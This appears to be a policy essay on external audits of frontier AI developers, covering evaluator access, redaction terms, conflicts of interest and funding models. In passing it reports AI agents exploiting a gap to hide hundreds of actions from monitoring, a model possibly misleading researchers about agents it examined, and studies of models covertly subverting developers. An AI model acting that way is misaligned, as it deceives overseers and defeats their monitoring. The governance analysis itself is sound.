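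GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They couldn't question the main model. OpenAI said it had shut that model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, 26 August. The outside researchers had not seen it beforehand, so readers should not take their report as confirming it.

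### September's promises and October's negotiations

In September both companies promised more independence than this. Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in the open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation addresses pressure that readers can't see, and should mean, at a minimum, that an assessor doesn't lose access for publishing bad news.

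In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch them work and barring them from working at another developer at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

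Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

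The anonymous accounts and the companies' answers are mostly compatible. Anthropic was asking some evaluators for approval rights but not others. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but it could still have wanted broad powers over their contents. OpenAI's description of standard practice is harder to accept, because the agreement for the summer's monitoring exercise gave METR and Redwood no right to disclose redactions. The Straits Times reports that they had that right in some earlier evaluations.

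On 14 October, according to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. These requests are modest, because a developer could grant all of them and still redact a great deal, as long as it disclosed that it had done so.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, as the top tier of a three-tier system for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is currently in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.

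METR is alone in the third tier. Its publication rights are similar to those in the second tier, but its six embedded staff have far more access. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

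Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic protects details of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. This barrier seems a better way to prevent leaks than banning evaluators from working for a second developer, because there are too few experienced evaluators for each company to have its own. However, it also makes it hard for the six embedded evaluators to check their findings with colleagues elsewhere in METR.

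The exception for privileged material could matter more than the one for architecture. Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating serious incidents, and parts of those investigations may then become privileged. An evaluator with excellent access to ordinary work could therefore have much worse access to the events that outsiders most want explained.

METR's right to contest redactions is valuable mainly because a company would rather not have an evaluator it chose call a redaction unjustified. But the evaluator can't show readers the missing passage, so readers would have to decide whom to believe. It would help if both sides agreed in advance on a neutral person, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to read the passage and announce whether the redaction was justified.

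Starting new evaluators with fewer rights makes some sense, since both sides need to learn what is sensitive. But the tiers also give Anthropic something to offer evaluators. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. This may not change what SecureBio writes, but for now SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval both to publish and to move up a tier.

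### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI had particular reason to be careful about what assessors published because California had just sued it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

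The table sets these agreements beside Anthropic's tiers.

| Arrangement | What the assessor can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Its findings, with redactions it can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can, with three exceptions | Much the same as in the second tier |
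| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Evidence on four agreed claims, over four months | Two reports, with redactions whose effects it can explain |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Its findings after redaction, but no results on models used only internally |
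| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models, partly to monitor training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week period with another of about eight weeks in early 2027. During that second period, Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

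### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. A team of six will study subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to thezvi, the team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions the team couldn't assess.

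OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. That rule would be hard to enforce alone because an unfavourable finding about training will nearly always involve something confidential, so OpenAI could usually give an acceptable reason. Apollo's better protection is its right to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

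A similar rule covers which data Apollo can see. OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the data would make OpenAI look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for logs that confirm this. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

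This protects OpenAI from rumours and from the mistakes employees sometimes make, but a request for an attestation also shows OpenAI what somebody told Apollo. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, so it may not be hard to guess who it was. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with a serious worry would therefore be unwise to raise it that way.

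Apollo has been open about these shortcomings. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation requires the same access as an employee, including to records that would be useful even if a developer were trying to hide something. Apollo considers its freedom to explain the terms publicly essential to the deal.

### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

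Many safety researchers think OpenAI didn't give the assessors the employee-like access it promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi adds that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

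The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought METR's assignment looked extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assignment is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Calvin still considered the four projects reasonable collaborations, and good ones if they lead to broader assessments with better terms.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

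Ahmad's point is partly fair, since few outsiders have ever been able to examine the records of a developer's largest reinforcement learning run. But the critics are right about the promise. An employee can normally message a colleague without asking for permission, and these assessors can't. OpenAI had to work out its own terms because standards were lacking, but that doesn't explain why it settled on less than its chief executive had offered two months earlier.

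### The dismissed researchers

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that an internal investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

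The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Balesni later recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access that same week, and asking colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment.

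Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company can have a legitimate complaint about how an employee handled secrets, even if the employee was trying to help an assessor. But the effect on the remaining staff is much the same whichever account is true. They know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs in a dispute over information. Unless OpenAI tells them clearly what they may say to an assessor, their safest course is to say very little. Anthropic told its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues, except on a few listed subjects, which at least gives them a rule they can follow.

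### Reading a report that a developer could edit

Suppose developers remove something important from one in five reports. If every assessor is allowed to say when this has happened, readers know to be careful with that report and can trust the other four more. If no assessor is, readers can't tell which report is affected and have to discount all five. Developers would probably also remove important material from more than one in five reports, because they can redact more freely when nobody may mention it.

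A redaction statement like the one on the Hugging Face report is therefore very useful, because readers learn from it that the authors believe nothing else important to their conclusions is missing from the text. It doesn't cover evidence the authors never saw, questions they had agreed not to ask, or sentences they softened themselves. To judge those, a reader has to look at the audit's scope, the authors' access and the list of interviews.

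When a developer can edit a report and the assessors can't disclose redactions, readers can believe the bad news it contains but can infer much less from the absence of bad news. For example, METR and Redwood's public summary described an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could have removed that finding but didn't, so it is probably true. However, readers can't conclude that it was the worst finding.

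Whether the new terms work will depend on how assessors and developers handle disagreements, and assessors could publish a record of those disagreements without revealing secrets. For each engagement, they could report how many redactions the developer requested and on what grounds, how many the assessors contested, and how many the developer then dropped. They could also report the number of refused interviews and declined attestations, and the number of days between the final draft and publication. AEF-1 already has assessors disclose limits on publication, and Illinois developers will have to justify their redactions starting in 2028, but publishing these figures would make companies easier to compare.

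The tally would need careful interpretation, because an assessor that never contests a redaction may be working with a reasonable developer or may be afraid of losing access. Comparing redaction rates for findings that reflect well and badly on the company would be more informative. If a developer removed the evidence behind 30% of unfavourable findings and only 10% of favourable ones, trade secrets would be a doubtful explanation, though unfavourable findings might involve more sensitive work.

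So far, few cases show whether these terms work. METR (2025) judged the redactions in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report justified on balance. Readers know how heavily Anthropic redacted the autumn study of its AI R&D only because METR was allowed to say so. The best evidence that the terms work would be a case in which an assessor publicly calls a redaction unjustified and the developer still invites that assessor back.

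## Can the same firm advise and audit?

An assessor may write a lenient report if it helped build the system it is examining or hopes to sell the developer more work, even if it is free to publish everything. A consultant's job is to help the client improve, while an auditor's job is to give the people who rely on the report a correct conclusion, even if the client dislikes it and changes nothing.

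Suppose a developer's monitoring system misses a third of the misbehaviour it should catch, and a consultant reduces that to a tenth. The consultant has done a good job, but if the standard allows only one miss in twenty, an auditor still has to report that the system fails. A firm that took both roles would have to tell the public that its own repair wasn't good enough.

### How advice can distort an audit

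Auditors who review their own earlier work face what accountants call a self-review threat, which is easy to overlook. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) presents a hypothetical auditor who finds that an insurer's pricing system overcharges people in some parts of town. The auditor plans the repair, adds new controls to the company's systems, and monitors compliance in later audits. The paper presents this as an example of auditing working well, and the customers do get fairer prices. But from the second audit on, the auditor is evaluating controls it designed, and can't report that they failed without admitting a mistake.

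Something similar happened in AI testing in 2026. The security firm Irregular measures how well models can hack and recommends safeguards, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* After its misconfigured tests let models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic hack outside organisations, Irregular investigated its own role and published the findings. The account didn't give the total number of incidents, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought it left key questions unanswered.

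Dependence on fees is a separate threat. If a firm charges a developer $600,000 for an audit, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the developer's business by 20 percentage points, that report would cost the firm $120,000 in expected revenue. If the firm also earns $10 million a year from advising the developer, the expected loss would be $2.12 million.

Auditors can also grow too familiar with a client's staff. After months of working with the same engineers, they may accept an explanation they would question from a stranger. Embedded assessors are especially prone to this because they see the same people every day.

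Auditors can favor a client without being dishonest. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounting cases. Some were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to accept its accounting, although no real client or fee was involved.

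### The case for letting one firm do both

Banning firms from auditing the developers they advise would reduce the choice of auditors in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists. If the world's best team at testing biological safeguards advises three developers, those three would have to use weaker auditors. An adviser also already knows where a company's systems are fragile, whereas a new auditor may spend weeks learning how they fit together.

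Some evidence from accounting suggests that an auditor's unfamiliarity with a company does harm. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company, and found no sign that it became more common when the relationship was long.

Supporters of letting one firm do both also point out that developers act on advice they asked for. OpenAI implemented most of METR's urgent recommendations on gpt-oss, and an outsider who had only given a verdict would probably have achieved less. But developers mostly ask for advice on problems they already want solved. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research doubts that assessors can sell outside assessments of training runs as debugging help, because a developer's own engineers are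 better at fixing the failures they are already working on. Outsiders are needed for the failures that the developer has least reason to examine.

An auditor can provide much of the benefit of advice without a consulting contract. It can say that a staff survey needs an answer below 1%, as METR did in May, and leave the company to write the new survey. METR would then have little of its own work to defend if it reviewed the results. If METR had written the questions, chosen the respondents and analysed the answers, someone else should do the review.

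### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-known failure involved all three threats. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and some of its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building.

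Enron had used a web of partnerships to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. Investigators working for Enron's board found that its auditor, Andersen, had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on those transactions. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

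Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen overlooked problems at Enron to keep a client that paid it large consulting fees. That is probably part of the explanation, but Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose if it had never sold Enron any advice.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 deals mainly with consulting by auditors. It bars a public company's auditor from keeping the company's books, designing its financial information systems, doing its internal audit or acting as its management, among other services. The auditor can still sell tax advice and some other services if the board's audit committee approves them in advance. The lead audit partner must hand over to someone else after five years. An audit firm must also wait a year before auditing a company that hired its chief executive or top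 finance officer from the firm's audit team.

Under the act, the company still pays for its own audit, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor. The auditor therefore depends less on the managers whose figures it checks, though it depends just as much on the company.

It isn't clear that the consulting ban improved audits. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct accounts from the years before the act. Companies that had paid their auditors to design financial systems or do internal audits, both of which Congress then banned, were not consistently more likely to need corrections. Companies that had bought tax services from their auditors needed fewer corrections. Corrections are an imperfect measure, because a compliant auditor may help hide an error, but the result is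 a reason not to treat Enron as typical.

### The trial in Gujarat

The evidence about who should choose and pay the auditor is much better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system at 473 plants.

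About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover an honest audit. Separate teams did back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

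Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. The improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully where they couldn't lose the client.

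The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The reform changed only how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, so more accurate reports seem to have been enough to change what the plants did.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, but the trial didn't test consulting. The researchers also introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. AI audits would also be harder to back-check. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, but it would need the same model version, the same internal records and weeks of work to check an AI audit.

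### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an independent assessment of its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, with the FTC's approval.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance. In December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through an outside app. The leak affected up to 87 million people.

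PwC measured Facebook's controls against a privacy programme that Facebook had written, and it relied partly on management's statements. An auditor with no financial ties to Facebook could have reached the same conclusion by that method, and nobody has shown that PwC softened its conclusion to please the company. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a new settlement. Under its terms, assessors must do their own fact-finding and testing and must not rely primarily on what managers tell them, and the FTC can remove an assessor.

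Independence rules would therefore not have prevented this failure alone. AVERI's lowest audit level has a similar weakness.

### How AI assessors earn their living

Frontier developers generally choose their own assessors, as the plants did in Gujarat before the trial. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in credits for its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline payment. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this policy use the term "Supplier" for the assessor, which fits a consultant better than an auditor. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had paid private consultants for some of the outside testing of its o3 model.

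Assessors disagree about whether to accept payment from the developers they assess. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate because it thinks a healthy industry has to pay its evaluators (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. This resembles the accountants' approach and has the same weakness, since a developer can still base its decision to rehire an evaluator on the last result.

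METR takes no money from AI companies. Donations from foundations and individuals provide most of its funding, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It has tightened its rules on donations from developers' employees over time. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by or at the direction of a frontier developer's employees.

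AVERI also refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, and it took no pay for an August test of a Google model. But MINT Research notes that AVERI accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. METR also uses significant amounts of free model access, and not only to evaluate the company that provides it. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy much of this access if it had to, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a developer's internal records. Auditors that refuse payment still depend on developers for that access, which may be a bigger dependence than money.

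METR also gives developers practical help. It published the results of its attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems only two weeks after its March review of the company's sabotage risk report. Helping to find weaknesses in a system is very different from designing it, so METR can still reasonably judge a risk report that relies on that monitoring. Its role as reviewer would be harder to defend if its staff had written the fixes.

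Commercial firms have more to lose from an unfavourable assessment. Accenture, which owns Faculty, is Anthropic's embedded assessor. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to sell AI services, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. Accenture profits when its clients trust Claude, so it has a reason to want a favourable assessment even if Anthropic pays nothing for one. A reader who learned of this arrangement from a footnote would be right to discount a favourable report, even though Faculty's testers may be excellent and may never think about the arrangement.

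OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is closer to consulting than to auditing, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. This is a good use of Goodfire's skills, and it becomes a problem only if OpenAI counts the work as independent scrutiny under the White House accord.

### People who change sides

Barnes worked at OpenAI before starting METR, and Brundage worked there before starting AVERI. Developers employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model, so assessors can hardly avoid hiring from them. Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may hold shares they can't yet sell, which gives them a stake in the company they are examining. Apollo removes anyone with such a stake from the evaluation.

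Moves from assessors to developers may matter more, because assessors who hope for a job at a developer have a reason not to annoy it. The pay makes these jobs tempting, and Barnes has complained that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit.

The best-known recent cases of assessors moving to developers don't fit that worry. Mikita Balesni, who had worked at Apollo, and Tomek Korbak, who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, were among the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October. Both have criticised OpenAI over outsiders' access. Former assessors may be an assessor's best allies inside a company. A rule on job moves should therefore target people who are negotiating for a job while they write the report, or who would have to judge their own recent work.

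### Independence rules in Illinois and California

Illinois SB 315 and California's AB 1405 handle these conflicts quite differently. The table compares the final texts, as given by the Illinois General Assembly and CalMatters.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
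| Audit fees | Allowed, if they don't depend on the results | Reasonable fees allowed |
| Auditing one's own work | No express rule | Forbidden if the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated the thing audited |
| Former employees of the developer | No express rule | Can't take part for 12 months if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
| Jobs with the developer | No express rule | Individuals can't seek or accept one while taking part in the audit |
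| Disclosure of conflicts | Required in the audit report | No separate item |

The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means only owning shares, a firm could earn $10 million a year from advising a developer and still audit it, provided the report disclosed any conflict. The same firm may also return a year later to audit the changes it recommended, and the law doesn't limit how detailed its recommendations can be.

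California's rules are clearly better on this point. Under them, the auditor in Farley and Lansang's example could find and explain the pricing fault, but couldn't install the new controls and then audit them. The ban has no time limit, so a firm that built a safeguard five years ago still can't audit it. Accenture's business with Anthropic would also have to pass California's broader test of whether a tie would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

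Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job with the developer days after signing the audit report. Earlier drafts were stricter and would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The California State Assembly's analysis of one draft described committee amendments meant to "further restrict the revolving door".

Licensed accountants in California can follow their profession's rules instead of this list. Those rules also prohibit auditors from taking over management's decisions, but they permit some advisory work with safeguards, so an accounting firm and a specialist AI auditor may face different limits. The California law has better rules than the Illinois law on who may do an audit, but unlike the Illinois law, it doesn't require anyone to have one.

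### Internal audit

Internal auditors are meant to give both assurance and advice. They are usually employees who examine how well the company manages its risks, but they report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. They might tell the board that the process for approving releases doesn't work, then advise managers on a better one.

Internal auditing has rules to limit self-review. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, an auditor who was responsible for an activity in the past 12 months is presumed not to be objective about it. If an internal audit team advised on a process, the team's head must make sure that the advice doesn't compromise a later audit, for example by assigning different people.

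*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The permanent staff could see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders would add expertise and some independence. The paper also compares what such a team might examine. Tests of a model's abilities give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly and can delay a release. Reviews of governance, for example of who can overrule the safety team, cost less and stay valid longer.

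An internal team can watch a company all year, which few outside assessors can do. But its members depend on the company for their salaries and often own its shares. They also write for the board, so their reports don't inform the public directly. An external auditor can use their work after checking it. The White House accord asks for both an internal team and an outside party. The two should be separate, since Andersen did both internal and external audits at Enron, and Sarbanes-Oxley now forbids the combination.

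### Who else could pay?

The alternatives to letting each developer hire its own auditor differ mainly in who selects the auditor. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

| Source of money | Who chooses the assessor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Usually the developer, which still controls access | Unpredictable, and critics may distrust the donors |
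| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers can stop contributing or try to influence the fund |
| Compulsory levy | A regulator or an independent board | The body may come to depend on a few large payers |
| Insurers | The insurer | Insurers care about losses they would have to cover |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each top developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that came to about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. The nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. The weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so a developer unhappy with its assessor could threaten to leave the fund.

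A levy removes that threat, but audits would still depend on the developers' money. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, paid fees that made up 12% to 15% of its regulator's revenue before it failed in 2008. The regulator had identified serious problems for years and done little about them. If five developers paid equal shares of an AI levy, each would supply 20%. A government could reduce the danger by fixing the budget in law and not letting developers choose their regulator, as American banks sometimes could.

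Insurers have long inspected what they insure. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV safety inspection bodies. An insurer loses money if its inspector misses a fault, so it wants an accurate report. But the policy limit caps its losses. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to treat an accident that causes $1 trillion of damage as worse than one that causes $1 billion. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks are global and may affect many clients at once, which makes them hard to insure at all.

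Random assignment, as in Gujarat, could work with either a fund or a levy, though the pool of assessors would be small. If eight firms were qualified to audit a developer but three had helped build its safeguards, only five would be eligible for the draw. Firms would then have to decide whether advising a developer was worth losing the chance to audit it.

Even the smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie envisage would probably pay for an audit at AVERI's third assurance level, so cost is unlikely to justify letting developers keep choosing their own auditors.
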